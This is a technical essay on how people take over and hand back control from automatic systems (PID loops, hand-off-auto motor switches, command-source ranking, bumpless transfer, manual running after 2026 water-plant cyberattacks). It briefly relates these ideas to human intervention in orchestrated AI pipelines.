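# Override and authority handoff in industrial and automotive control, and what carries over to orchestrated AI pipelines

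## Control loops, operating modes and the ways a person can intervene

Override and authority handoff let a person take control of a machine from an automatic system and later give it back. Authority is the right, at a given moment, to have one's commands reach the machine. A handoff transfers that right from one party to another. An override is an input that takes precedence over the automatic command while it lasts or until someone resets it. Engineers have built both into motor starters, chemical plants, cars and aircraft for decades and have a long record of how they fail. Developers of AI systems now face a related problem, because groups of AI models carry out long tasks that a person may want to stop, correct or take over partway through.

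The effect of an intervention depends partly on the controller, the device or program that reads measurements and sets an actuator such as a valve or a steering motor. Most industrial controllers follow one simple rule, which causes a problem when a person tries to help.

### The feedback loop

A heated tank shows the parts of a feedback loop. Gruesbeck's *Dynamics of a Heated Tank with Proportional Integral Differential (PID) Control* simulates a well-stirred tank in which liquid flows in at a constant rate, a heater warms it, and a thermocouple in the outlet stream measures its temperature. In MathWorks' *Temperature Control in a Heat Exchanger*, the heat comes from steam, and the actuator is the steam valve. The controller compares the measured temperature with the setpoint, which is the temperature it has to hold, and uses the difference, called the error, to compute a valve position.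 The valve changes the flow of heat, which changes the temperature, and the next measurement returns the result to the controller, completing the loop. A disturbance is anything that pushes the temperature away from the setpoint and that the controller works to cancel, such as a colder feed.

The simplest rule opens the valve in proportion to the error. Say the tank should stand at 60°C and normally needs the valve 40 percent open. Colder feed arrives, the temperature drops, and the valve opens further. But the extra opening lasts only as long as the error, so the tank has to stay slightly too cool to keep the valve open far enough. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) quantify this error for a simulated process. After a change of setpoint, proportional control with a gain (the strength of the response) of 1 left half of the change permanently uncorrected. A gain of 2 left a third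 and a gain of 5 left about a sixth. At a gain of 8 the loop became unstable.

Integral action removes the leftover error. The controller adds up the error over time and moves the valve according to the running total. The textbook page *Integral (Reset) Control* describes a mechanical version in which a float in a vessel sets the speed of a motor that drives a valve. The motor stops only when the liquid level is exactly at its setpoint. In general, the valve and the temperature cannot both come to rest while an error remains, because the total would still be changing and would keep moving the valve. Åström and Murray point out that this proof requires only that a resting state exists, and that the process need not be linear or even stay the same over time.

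An operator who thinks the batch needs more heat might open a small hand valve on a pipe that bypasses the control valve, adding as much steam as opening the control valve another 10 percentage points would. The temperature rises above 60°C, the error changes sign, and the running total falls. The control valve then closes from 40 percent to about 30, cancelling the added steam and returning the tank to 60°C. The temperature measurement can't be used to distinguish a person's deliberate adjustment from a change in the weather, and a controller with strong integral action cancels both quickly.

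An operator who wants a hotter tank therefore has to change the setpoint or take the controller out of automatic. The course notes *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* list an operator moving an actuator by hand alongside stuck valve stems and system failures, and recommend sending the valve's real position back to the controller. The controller's next calculation then starts from that position, but it still drives the temperature toward the old setpoint, so the operator's change doesn't last. If the operator clamps the valve so that the controller cannot move it, the error persists and the controller's running total of that error can keep growing until someone releases the valve.

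Controllers of this family are nearly everywhere. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used PID, the standard combination of proportional, integral and derivative action. Derivative action responds to how fast the error is changing. In a later survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4 percent of controllers used only the proportional and integral parts, and 1.9 percent used anything more advanced. Advanced controllers usually sit one level up and send setpoints to PID controllers, which still move the valves.

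### Manual and automatic mode

The simplest form of handoff is a change between automatic and manual mode. In automatic mode, the controller continually computes the actuator command from the measurement and the setpoint. In manual mode, a person sets the command directly, often with raise and lower buttons, and the measurement no longer affects it.

The textbook page *Practical PID Controller Features* lists start-up, shutdown, emergencies and maintenance as the usual reasons for switching a controller to manual. For example, a technician may need to disconnect a tank's temperature transmitter to calibrate it. If the controller stays in automatic, it may respond to the lost signal as if the tank had gone cold and open the steam valve wide. In manual, the valve stays where it is, and the operator can read a second thermometer, if there is one, and adjust the valve by hand until the technician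 has finished.

Some protections apply only in certain modes. The same page describes a flow controller with a minimum output of 5 percent, which keeps some liquid moving through a pump. In automatic the valve cannot close further than that, but in manual an operator can shut it completely. In crude designs, switching back to automatic makes the valve jump to whatever position the controller has been calculating in the meantime. Many controllers also have a cascade mode, in which the setpoint comes from another controller.

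Manual mode has also been common. A 1993 article cited in *PID Control* (Åström and Hägglund, 2020) found more than 30 percent of installed controllers running in manual. The figure is old, and it comes from a list of complaints about poor tuning and faulty equipment, so it probably reflects bad loops as much as operators' preferences.

### Four meanings of "override"

Engineers use the word for at least four different things, and in two of them the person is on the losing side.

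When a person takes over a device, their commands replace the automatic ones at the actuator. For example, after a driver cancels cruise control by touching the brake pedal, the driver alone controls the car's speed until they press "resume". Switching to manual mode is also a takeover, as is using a switch at a motor to bypass the plant's computer. A command source is any party whose commands a device may accept. Rockwell Automation's *PMTR Command Source*, which documents a block of motor-control software, ranks "Hand", meaning control by wiring or logic outside the block, above every other command source.

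A person can override a controller without switching it off. For example, a driver using cruise control can press the accelerator to pass a truck. Cruise control stays engaged while the car speeds up, and the car returns to the set speed after the driver lifts off. The person and the controller both have some authority during the override. The design determines how their inputs combine and whether the controller works against the person. If the loop has integral action, this arrangement is the most prone to the problem in the heated tank example.

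An interlock is a condition that the equipment always checks. If the condition fails, the equipment blocks the command or stops running. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open, whatever the user presses, and opening the door stops it. An interlock does not compute a better setting.

In one sense of "override", a constraint controller displaces another controller. Two or more controllers share one actuator, and logic selects the one whose limit matters at that moment. From the driver's seat, adaptive cruise control works this way. The car holds the driver's chosen speed on an open road and switches to keeping a safe distance when it detects a vehicle ahead (Nilsson, 2016). AIChE's process-safety glossary entry *Override Control* uses the term this way, for a second loop that takes over the shared actuator in an abnormal condition so that control continues without a break.

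*Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) describes a gas well where a controller can override the operator. The operator sets the opening of the feed valve by hand, but opening it too far can pull the well pressure below 170 bar and damage the reservoir. A pressure controller therefore computes its own valve opening, and a selector automatically applies the smaller of the two, so control changes hands without anyone having to act. The operator can always close the valve further but can never open it past the controller's value.

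Limits can also conflict, so somebody has to rank them in advance. Skogestad's other example is a cow barn with one fan, which normally runs at 50 percent. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million, which requires a faster fan when the barn is crowded. The temperature should stay above 5°C, which requires a slower fan in winter. On a cold night with many cows, the fan cannot meet both limits. The design places the carbon dioxide selector last, next to the fan, so the carbon dioxide limit takes priority and the barn gets colder. The order of the two selectors sets the ranking, so anyone who reads the diagram can see it.

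Skogestad (2023) dislikes the word "override" for this arrangement because it suggests an improvised fix, when the result is usually the best available steady operation. The word is also ambiguous. In Rockwell's motor block, "Override" means priority logic that outranks the operator, while in Rockwell Automation's *Process High or Low Selector (PHLS)*, "Override Select" means choosing among competing controllers. If an engineer asks whether a system "has an override", a truthful yes could mean any of four things.

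Equipment often combines gradual correction with automatic shutdown. Instrumentation Tools' *Override Control Functions* describes a pump with two protections against running dry: a level controller that reduces pumping as the liquid gets low, and a separate switch that shuts the pump down. The controller's setpoint must be above the switch's trip point, or the switch will stop the pump before the controller can reduce the pumping.

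### Fixed and inspectable controllers

A controller is fixed if, during operation, its rule for turning inputs and internal state into output changes only when someone deliberately changes it. A controller is inspectable if a person can read its rule and internal state and use them to predict its next output. The ordinary tank controller is both. Its rule consists of a couple of gains, and its internal state is one running total. If the integral part moves the valve by half a percent per minute for each degree of error, and the tank stays two degrees too cool, an operator at the panel can work out that the valve will open by one percent over the next minute.

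The running total changes constantly, which is why people sometimes call integral action "adaptive", as Åström and Hägglund mention. But the rule that produces the total stays the same, so the controller still counts as fixed. Many plants also restrict who can change the rule. *Practical PID Controller Features* describes an analog system, Foxboro's SPEC 200, that had its setpoint and mode controls on the control room panel. The tuning adjustments could be in racks in a separate room, which the plant could keep operators out of.

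A neural network controller can be fixed without being inspectable. The network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers, called weights, that are set by training. If an engineer trains one to run the steam valve and freezes the weights at installation, the same inputs and internal state will give the same valve position next year. But the engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to tell from the printout what the valve will do when cold feed meets a half-empty tank. Running a copy of the network would show what the valve does for one exact set of readings, without giving the engineer a rule to apply to the next set.

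A self-tuning controller that revises its gains as it runs and shows them on a screen is inspectable but not fixed, so a prediction based on Monday's gains may be wrong by Thursday. The common push-button autotuner changes the gains only when a person starts it, so the change is deliberate. It runs a short experiment on the process, installs new gains and then leaves them alone. A network that keeps learning while it operates is neither fixed nor inspectable.

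Simple parts can also combine to produce complex behavior. Skogestad notes that networks of PID controllers and selectors can chatter, switching rapidly back and forth, and can even behave chaotically for some settings with noisy measurements. A person could still compute the next output of such a network, but predicting its behavior over the next hour would be much harder.

### Orchestrated AI pipelines

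In an orchestrated AI pipeline, a coordinating program or model, called the orchestrator, assigns, checks and replans the tasks of several AI models or agents (models that can take actions, such as searching files or sending messages). For example, a company might use such a pipeline to check its monthly supplier invoices. The orchestrator assigns one agent to extract the amounts, a second to match them to purchase orders, and a third to draft emails about discrepancies. If the second agent cannot match an invoice, the orchestrator has the first agent reread the scan or adds a step to look for a missing order. If an accountant corrects an amount by hand partway through and nothing records that a person made the correction, a later check may flag it as a mismatch. The orchestrator may then have the amount extracted again, which would restore the old figure.

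The accountant's trouble resembles that of the operator with the hand valve, but the remedies may not carry over equally well. Some depend only on the override layer, the part of a system that decides whose command reaches the actuator, as distinct from the controller, which computes the commands. For example, a switch that disconnects a motor from its controller works the same whether the controller is a PID loop or a neural network. Other remedies require knowing and adjusting the controller's internal state. To return the steam valve to automatic without a jump, an engineer has to know that the controller keeps a running total and be able to set that total to match the valve's present position. An orchestrator may keep its plan in a form that nobody can adjust so precisely. For each pattern from plants and vehicles, we should therefore ask whether it relies only on the override layer or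 also on knowing the controller.

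## The hand-off-auto switch on a motor and the ranking of command sources

The switch that lets a person bypass a plant's computer is often a three-position knob on or near the motor starter, labeled Hand, Off and Auto. In Hand the motor runs on a person's command, in Auto it runs when an automatic device signals it to, and in Off it doesn't run. The switch needs only two electrical contacts to set whether the person or the automatic device has authority over the motor. In larger plants, several more sources may send commands to the same motor, so the software has to rank them.

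### Two contacts and a coil

Eaton's *Basic Wiring for Motor Contol* (2007), a refresher course for people who modify the company's starters, describes the two circuits in a motor starter. The power circuit carries the motor's current, and the control circuit carries current through a magnet coil. The coil pulls the power contacts closed, so anything that completes the control circuit runs the motor.

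In the simplest automatic arrangement for a pump that fills a tank, a float switch closes when the level is low and alone completes the control circuit. Schneider Electric's *How can manual override of an automatic control system be implemented?* adds a selector switch with two contacts, each of which closes only when the knob is in its position. Auto closes the first contact, which is in series with the float switch, so current reaches the coil only when the level is low. Hand closes the second contact, which is in parallel with the float switch, so current bypasses the float switch and the pump runs even if the tank is full. At Off, both contacts are open and no current can reach the coil.

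The knob stays where someone leaves it, so a pump left in Hand will restart by itself when power returns after a failure. Eaton warns that a motor on a contact that stays closed restarts this way, with no protection for anyone working on the machine. A start button prevents this because its contact springs open and someone has to press it again.

Off sits between Hand and Auto, so one turn from either side stops the motor. When an engineer posting as rivecar44 asked about this order on an electricians' forum, another member explained it with an example. An operator running a pump in Hand finds a leaking gasket on a strainer and stops the pump with a local button. The tank is low, so the pump would start at once in Auto. If the order were Hand, Auto, Off, the operator would have to turn the knob through Auto to reach Off, and the pump would start and spray liquid.

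The drawback is that every change between Hand and Auto also stops the motor, at least briefly. One member of the forum argued for the order Hand, Auto, Off because it allows a smooth change between manual and computer control. A brief pause hardly matters for a pump filling a tank.

### Which protections survive in Hand

The overload relay usually works in both Hand and Auto. A jammed or overworked motor draws too much current, and the relay responds to the resulting heat by opening the control circuit before the motor burns out. In Eaton's diagram, the relay's contact comes after the Hand and Auto paths rejoin, so the coil's current passes through it in either position.

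A protective device wired only into the Auto path does nothing in Hand. For example, a switch that opens when the pump's supply runs low could be wired in series with the float switch. It would keep the pump from running dry in Auto, but in Hand the current would bypass it. Placing it with the overload contact, on the path shared by Hand and Auto, would protect the pump in both positions. An electrician can see from the wiring diagram where the switch is, but an operator can't tell from the knob whether the pump is protected in Hand.

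Practice varies even within one plant. A member of the same forum described a site where Hand bypassed every interlock except the overload relay. On most machines there, the knob sprang back to the center, and workers used Hand only to check that a machine was safe to work on. They ran it briefly in Hand, locked out its power at the starter, and tried Hand again to confirm that nothing moved. Motors with variable-speed drives ran at only 15 hertz during this test, a quarter of normal speed on the American 60-hertz supply.

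The reactors' cooling-water pumps were an exception. Their knobs stayed in Hand so that operators could keep the pumps running if the process control failed, and an extra contact set the temperature mixing valve to cooling water only. This is one person's recollection, but it describes the same label being used for a brief safety check on most machines and for an emergency operating mode on the cooling pumps.

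### The place of control and the mode of control

The labels get more confusing when one motor has two switches. If the knob at the pump is in Hand and another on the control-room panel is in Auto, the labels don't show which one controls the motor. *Clear Up Your HOA Confusion* (Alexander, 2016) cites Josh Niemi, an engineer at the automation company SCADAware, who argues that "hand-off-auto" conflates where control comes from with how the device determines its output. Hand refers to a place, the starter itself, while Auto refers to a mode in which process conditions determine the output.

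The mixture did little harm when each device had one switch, because operating a device by hand also meant standing next to it. Plants now have programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are industrial computers that run equipment, and SCADA systems, the networks and screens operators use to supervise it. An operator in the control room can set a pump to run continuously, but a hand-off-auto switch has no position for this kind of remote manual control.

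Niemi would label a switch that selects the control location Local-Off-Remote or Hand-Off-Remote, and one that selects the mode Manual-Off-Auto. A plant should avoid labels that mix the two, such as Local-Off-Auto, and avoid repeating a switch in several places unless the application needs it. Manufacturers don't agree on the words, though. In the Honeywell software block described in ManualsLib's *Process Displays*, "Hand" means manual operation from an operator's screen, and manual operation outside the block is called "Bypass".

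*Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) describes how the international standard IEC 61850 handles commands to open or close a circuit breaker in an electrical substation. Each command carries a number that identifies both where it came from and whether a person or an automatic program issued it. Operators have the number 1 at the bay (the local group of equipment), 2 at the station and 3 at the remote control center. Automatic programs at the same places have 4, 5 and 6.

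Authority depends only on where a command comes from, not on whether a person or a program sends it. In one test, Corna and Oliveira gave authority to the bay. The device that operates the breaker then accepted commands from its own front display and from an automatic controller in the bay, but blocked every command from the station and the remote center, even those from human operators. No authority setting can block someone who operates the breaker by hand at the equipment itself.

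### Nine command sources for one motor

Rockwell Automation's *Process Motor (PMTR)* documents the motor-control block mentioned earlier, which is ready-made PLC software that starts and stops one motor. The block has nine command sources, ranked from highest to lowest priority.

| Rank | Command source | Whose commands reach the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand | Wiring or logic outside the block, typically a switch at the motor |
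| 2 | Out of Service | Nobody's |
| 3 | Maintenance | Maintenance staff, through the operator's screen |
| 4 | Override | Priority logic in the plant's software |
| 5 | External | Outside logic, such as a field panel or a higher-level SCADA system |
| 6 | Program locked | The plant's program, and the operator cannot take over |
| 7 | Program | The plant's program, but the operator can take over |
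| 8 | Operator locked | The operator at a screen, and the program cannot take over |
| 9 | Operator | The operator at a screen, but the program can take over |

In the table, the operator at a screen ranks lowest and the person at the hardwired switch ranks highest. One good reason is that the motor can injure the person standing next to it. Schneider Electric's *Priority of Control Mode* gives a similar order for a transfer switch, which moves a load from one electrical supply to another. The physical handle interrupts all eight other modes, and automatic mode comes last.

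The bottom four rows of Rockwell's table are easy to misread because they rank Program above Operator, yet the program cannot take control while Operator is locked. Rockwell Automation's *Process Command Source (PCMDSRC)*, which covers the part of the block that selects the source, describes Operator and Program as two states of one selector with a lock. While the selector is unlocked, either party can take authority from the other. By default, the operator gets authority if both request it at the same instant, and also when the system powers up.

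Of the higher sources, Override can break an operator's lock by default and External cannot, but a designer can change either setting. After a restart, such as one following a power cut, a technician who had taken the pump for maintenance still has it, but an operator who had locked it has to lock it again.

How long a claim lasts depends on the kind of signal. Most commands are one-shot, meaning the block carries out the command once and clears it. If the plant's program takes authority this way and then crashes, it keeps authority until another command or a higher source moves it. Hand and Override use held signals, so their authority ends when the signal does. Designers can also choose held signals for External's claim, the program's claim and the program's lock.

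While Hand has authority, the block treats the motor as outside its control and copies the motor's real state, running or stopped. When authority returns, the block's command already matches what the motor is doing, so the transfer itself doesn't start or stop the motor. This is the simplest form of tracking, and it is enough because the motor is only on or off. Tracking for a controller with a running total requires a calculation.

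### A pump changes hands

Suppose the plant's program is running a pump that fills a tank. An operator takes and locks control at the screen, leaving the pump running. The operator now has authority, and the block rejects the program's start and stop commands.

The tank is nearly full, and separate priority logic sends an override signal with a stop command. If the setting that lets Override break a lock is on, as it is by default, Override takes authority and the pump stops. If the setting is off, the operator keeps authority and the pump keeps running. A designer who needs the pump to stop in either case has to use an interlock, which doesn't depend on who has authority.

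An override can also start the pump, and the operator may then have trouble stopping it because, by default, the block accepts the operator's Stop command only while the operator has authority. Rockwell Automation's *PMTR motor settings* lists an option that makes the command available at all times. If the operator uses the command while the program, an override or another source has authority, someone has to reset the block before the pump can start again.

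Next, a technician at the pump turns the switch to Hand, which gives the technician authority even if the override signal is still present. The pump now runs through the switch's own contact, so interlocks that exist only in the block's software cannot stop it.

When the job is done, the technician turns the knob back toward Auto. The knob passes through Off, and the pump stops. Suppose the switch signals Hand to the block in both the Hand and Off positions. The block then records that the pump has stopped, and the pump stays off when the knob reaches Auto. If the override signal has ended, authority returns to the operator, whose lock is still in place, and the operator has to press Start to run the pump again. If the override signal is still active, authority goes to Override under the default setting and to the operator under the other setting.

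If the wiring signals Hand only when the knob is in the Hand position, the block regains authority while the knob is still at Off. If someone later turns a running pump from Auto to Off, the pump stops without a command from the block. By default, the block treats this as a fault that needs a reset.

Schneider Electric's *Can you configure a TeSys Island starter to function with HOA?* describes a way to wire a networked starter that avoids this problem. Off and Hand both send a signal that makes the starter ignore the PLC, and Hand also sends a second signal that runs the motor. But Auto sends neither signal, so if the wire for the first signal breaks while the knob is at Off, the starter returns to the PLC's control and the motor could start. In the two-contact circuit, a broken wire at the switch can only keep the motor from running.

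### The European rule on selecting a mode

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) sets safety requirements for machinery. Under it, the selected mode "must override all other control or operating modes" except the emergency stop. If a machine's modes need different protective measures or working procedures, the machine must have a selector that can be locked in each position, and each position must correspond to a single mode.

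The Directive has a separate rule for machines with several control positions, such as a panel at each end of a conveyor. Using one position must disable the others, except for their stop controls, so a Stop button can keep working at a panel that has otherwise lost authority. In Rockwell's block, the designer has to turn that behavior on for the operator's screen.

Pilz's *Must an operating mode selector switch be safely evaluated?* adds the minimum requirement that turning a mode selector must not by itself start the machine. Turning a simple hand-off-auto switch to Hand does start the machine, because the switch is both a mode selector and a start control. A machine that falls under this rule therefore needs a separate start button.

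The Directive is strictest about work with a guard open or a protective device disabled. The selector must then disable all other modes and allow dangerous functions only while someone holds the control, and only under reduced-risk conditions. It must also prevent anyone from triggering those functions by touching a sensor. A design that cannot meet all of these conditions needs other measures to make the work area safe. The plant described on the electricians' forum takes much the same approach with its spring-return knobs and 15-hertz test speed.

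Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is replacing the Directive, also limits what a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can do. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working.

### Running by hand after a cyberattack

A hardwired Hand position is particularly useful when nobody can trust the computers, because its contact doesn't depend on the PLC, the network or the operator's screen. "Hand" in the Honeywell block would help less, because an attacker who disables the screens also disables that form of manual control.

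In late July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota over two days (WaterWorld, *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*, 2026). In the town of Braham, they disabled the computerized controls, which shut down the well and the treatment plant. A local operator discovered on a Monday morning that the plant's pump wasn't working (McLaughlin, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*, 2026). The town relied on the water in its tower (Stengle and Tucker, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, 2026). Staff had the plant running again in less than two hours (Security Today, *Minnesota Water Facilities Shift to Manual Operations Following Cyberattacks*, 2026).

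Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost automated controls or communications but kept their water and wastewater systems running with manual procedures. By early August, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents. According to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026), some intelligence officials suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed who was responsible.

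Manual operation can last much longer than it did in Braham. On March 14, 2026, ransomware hit a server at the water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota. Staff unplugged the server and ran the plant manually for about 16 hours, according to DysruptionHub's *Minot water plant ransomware incident forces manual operations in North Dakota* (2026). In September 2024, Arkansas City, Kansas, switched its water treatment plant to manual operation as a precaution after a suspected ransomware attack. The city manager reported no interruption to the supply, according to WaterISAC's *Incident Awareness* (2024).

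These reports measure the burden of manual running in hours, not dollars. Much of that burden is the need for constant attention. With a pump in Hand, the float switch no longer stops it when the tank is full, so a person has to watch the level and turn the knob in time. Some utilities in the 2026 attacks had their service disrupted. LevelBlue, a security company with an interest in selling protection, lists lost pressure, flooding, boil-water notices and extended manual operation among the effects across the wider campaign. The FBI warned that a loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater into the pipes.

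## Moving a temperature loop between manual and automatic without a jump

Copying a motor's state is enough to prepare for a handoff, but a steam valve can be anywhere between shut and fully open, and its controller also keeps a running total of past error. Engineers call a change of mode bumpless if it causes no jump in the actuator command.

Switching from automatic to manual is easy because the manual command starts at the controller's last output. Switching back is harder because the controller's output may be far from the operator's.

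### The control law and its memory

A controller with proportional and integral action, or PI controller, computes

u = Kp·e + I

Here u is the controller's output, in this case the valve opening in percent. The error e is the setpoint minus the measurement, in °C. The gain Kp is the number of percentage points of valve opening that the controller adds for each degree of error. I is the integral, the running total from the heated-tank example, also in percent. While the controller is in automatic, the integral changes at the rate

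dI/dt = Kp·e/Ti

where Ti is the integral time in seconds. If the error stays constant, the integral takes Ti seconds to add as much valve opening as the proportional part, Kp·e, gives immediately.

Suppose an operator is heating a tank in manual with the valve 60 percent open. The setpoint is 80°C, the measurement is 78°C, Kp is 2 percent per °C and Ti is 100 seconds. The error is 2°C, so the proportional part is 4 percent. The integral part is still 30 percent from the last time the controller ran in automatic, when the feed was warmer. If the operator now switches to automatic, the output is 4 + 30 = 34 percent. The valve closes by 26 percentage points even though the tank is already too cool.

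The integral then rises by 2 × 2/100 = 0.04 percent a second. At that rate, the valve would need almost eleven minutes to get back to 60 percent. In practice the tank would cool and the error would grow, which would make the valve recover faster.

A controller that keeps integrating while in manual has the opposite problem. With the same two-degree error, its integral would grow by 144 percentage points in an hour, and the valve would open fully at the switch to automatic. MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer Between Manual and PID Control* simulates a handoff with and without protection. A manual signal brings the process to its target of 40, and a PID controller takes over after 150 seconds. The vertical axis of the graph of measured output goes up to 50 with protection and 600 without it.

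### Calculating the integral backwards

Setting the integral so that the controller's output equals the operator's prevents the jump. In the example, the integral is 60 − 4 = 56 percent, so the valve stays at 60 percent at the switch. It then starts to open at 0.04 percent a second because the tank is still two degrees too cool. Engineers call this method back-calculation. *What Is the Definition of PID Bumpless Transfer?* (McMillan, 2015) cites the same subtraction from the dictionary of the International Society of Automation.

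Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a controller that switches between manual and automatic without a jump in its output, for two kinds of manual mode. In one, the operator sets the output through software. In the other, the operator uses a hardware hand/auto station that bypasses the controller, and a signal called the tieback sends the station's output back to the controller. In both cases, the controller calculates the integral term so that automatic control starts from the output the operator set.

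A controller can also make the correction continuously, which engineers call tracking:

dI/dt = Kp·e/Ti + (u_actual − u)/Tt

The new term compares u_actual, the command the valve is following, with u, the output the controller computed. Tt is the tracking time in seconds, and a shorter Tt corrects faster. In automatic, with the valve free to move, the two values are equal and the term is zero. In manual, the term moves the integral until the computed output is close to the operator's.

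With a tracking time of 10 seconds, the 26-point gap in the example shrinks to about 9 points after 10 seconds and to less than 1 after 30. The gap doesn't settle at exactly zero because the error keeps adding to the integral. Åström and Murray note that tracking is ideal only when that contribution is zero. Here the computed output settles at 60.4 percent, so the switch moves the valve by 0.4 points.

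With a tracking time of 100 seconds, equal to Ti, the output would settle at 64 percent. The remaining gap is always Kp·e·Tt/Ti. A designer who wants no jump should therefore keep the tracking time short, though a larger gap is sometimes useful.

### Which setpoint to use after the switch

Bumpless transfer sets the valve's position only at the moment of the switch. After that, the position depends on the setpoint, which is usually the more important choice.

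If the controller keeps its old setpoint of 80°C, it slowly opens the valve and warms the tank by two degrees. That is fine if the operator was bringing the tank to 80°C anyway. But if the operator chose 78°C because the batch was starting to foam, the controller will undo that decision over the next few minutes, with no jump to alert anyone.

The alternative is setpoint tracking, in which the setpoint follows the measurement while the loop is in manual. At the switch to automatic, the setpoint is 78°C, the error is zero and the back-calculated integral is 60 percent. The valve stays where it is, and the controller holds the temperature the operator reached. Cruise control offers drivers both choices, since "set" adopts the car's current speed and "resume" returns to the previously set speed.

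Engineers use "bumpless" for both. Brian Hrankowsky, the pharmaceutical company engineer whose question McMillan answers, estimated that 99 percent of uses of the term in his company's plants meant that the setpoint matches the measurement at the switch, and the other 1 percent meant only that the output doesn't jump. The estimate covers one company, but it shows that two engineers could agree on "bumpless transfer" and expect different temperatures an hour later.

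Setpoint tracking makes sense when the operator went to manual to find a better operating point, but not when the target comes from somewhere else, in which case the controller should keep the old setpoint. Hrankowsky cites packaged machines whose selected recipe fixes the setpoint, so that starting or stopping the machine only changes the controller's mode. Another example is a controller that doses chemicals to correct the pH of wastewater and goes into manual whenever the feed pump stops. The required pH is the same after the pause, so the controller shouldn't adopt whatever value the standing liquid has drifted to.

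Setpoint tracking can also hide a mistake. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* describes a control block whose deviation alarms compare the measurement with the setpoint. If an operator accidentally leaves the tank at 78°C and the setpoint has followed it there, the deviation is zero and those alarms don't trigger.

McMillan says that every loop needs bumpless transfer, whatever its setpoint, and that setpoint tracking should be a separate option chosen to suit the process and its operators. Products generally work this way. In Rockwell's block, setpoint tracking in manual is off by default. The controller in a Yokogawa instrument has separate options for tracking in manual, when a remote system sets the output directly, and during a local override. An engineer can't tell from the word "bumpless" in a specification what a loop will do after a handoff,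 and has to look up these settings.

A related jump can occur when authority passes between command sources, for example from an operator using a setpoint of 75°C to a plant program with a stored setpoint of 80°C. By default, Rockwell's block makes the stored settings of the program, the operator and outside logic track each other. These settings don't follow values set by an override or by Hand unless the designer turns on another option.

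### Conditioned transfer

McMillan recommends setpoint tracking for some chemical processes even when the operator's temperature is only a step toward another. The batch program puts the loop in automatic with the setpoint at 78°C, then raises the setpoint to 80°C. The proportional part immediately adds 4 points, so the valve moves to 64 percent and continues to open. If the setpoint had been 80°C throughout, the valve would have started at 60 percent and, with the temperature unchanged, taken 100 seconds to reach 64.

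This deliberate jump is close to conditioned transfer, which Peng, Vrancic and Hanus (1996) argue is more suitable than bumpless transfer in *Anti-windup, bumpless, and conditioned transfer techniques for PID controllers*. Their method uses the "realizable reference", the setpoint that would have led the controller to produce the output actually applied. For a tank that has been steady at 78°C with the valve at 60 percent, the realizable reference is 78°C. On the return to automatic, the controller responds as it would to an ordinary setpoint change from 78°C to 80°C.

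The diagrams in *Discussion on the short sightedness phenomenon of the conditioning technique* (Vrančić, Huba and colleagues) show that this technique replaces the integral in a PI controller with a smoothed copy of the actual output. The smoothing time is Ti. This is mathematically the same as the tracking formula with Tt equal to Ti, which is why that setting left a gap of 4 points.

The example tank can therefore return to automatic in four ways:

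| Method | Integral at the switch | Valve just after the switch | What the valve does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale integral, setpoint stays at 80°C | 30% | 34% | Opens by 0.04% a second at first |
| Back-calculated integral, setpoint stays at 80°C | 56% | 60% | Opens by 0.04% a second at first |
| Setpoint follows the measurement to 78°C | 60% | 60% | Stays still |
| Conditioned transfer to 80°C | 60% | 64% | Opens by 0.04% a second at first |

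A jump of 4 points is probably harmless. With a gain of 10 and an error of five degrees, the jump would be 50 points, and the sudden demand for steam could disturb other equipment on the same supply. McMillan warns about such effects and notes that a large movement may worry operators even when it is harmless. One remedy is to limit how fast the valve or the steam-flow setpoint can change. Conditioned transfer is best when the setpoint is right, the process is slow to reach it and the steam supply can take the extra load; otherwise, the gentler start is safer.

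### Storing the output instead of the integral

Some controllers avoid most of the calculation by computing only the change in output since the last cycle. This is the velocity form, also called the incremental form:

new output = previous output + change in the proportional part + change in the integral part

With one cycle a second, the example gives 60 + 0 + 0.04 = 60.04 percent. The previous output is the operator's 60 percent, so there is no separate integral that could be out of date. Sundström, Hägglund and colleagues chose this form for their published code in *Reference Implementation of the PID Controller*, partly because its state is the output. In manual, the code stores the operator's output as the previous output on every cycle, so the switch to automatic needs no special check.

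The velocity form can also prevent a jump when an engineer changes the gain. In the basic PI law, raising Kp from 2 to 3 when the error is 2 degrees immediately adds 2 percentage points to the output. Rockwell's PPID block uses the velocity form and suppresses this jump by default.

Controllers without integral action are an exception. A purely proportional controller computes its output as Kp·e plus a fixed bias. If it instead added changes to the operator's last output, the loop's resting temperature would shift permanently, because there is no integral term to correct it. The code by Sundström and colleagues therefore returns to the fixed bias, which makes the output jump. Rockwell's older PID instruction instead changes the bias to match the operator's output and keeps the new bias afterwards, unless an engineer turns this off.

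### Windup, the same fault without a person

A valve that reaches its limit has the same effect on the integral as an operator who holds the valve still. Suppose very cold feed enters the tank and the controller computes an opening of 120 percent. The valve stops at 100 percent, the tank stays too cool, and the error keeps adding to the integral, which engineers call integral windup. With the example's settings, an error of five degrees lasting ten minutes adds 60 percentage points. When the feed warms up, the valve stays fully open until the computed output falls below 100 percent. The integral falls only while the error is negative, so the tank has to overheat first.

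Åström and Murray simulate windup in a car whose cruise control is holding 20 metres per second. Five seconds into the run, the car meets a hill so steep that it slows down even with the throttle fully open. The engine has just enough power to regain the speed, which it does at 25 seconds. By then the integral has grown so much that the controller's output is still above full throttle. The car goes well above the set speed and doesn't settle until about 40 seconds. Adding the tracking term eliminates the large overshoot.

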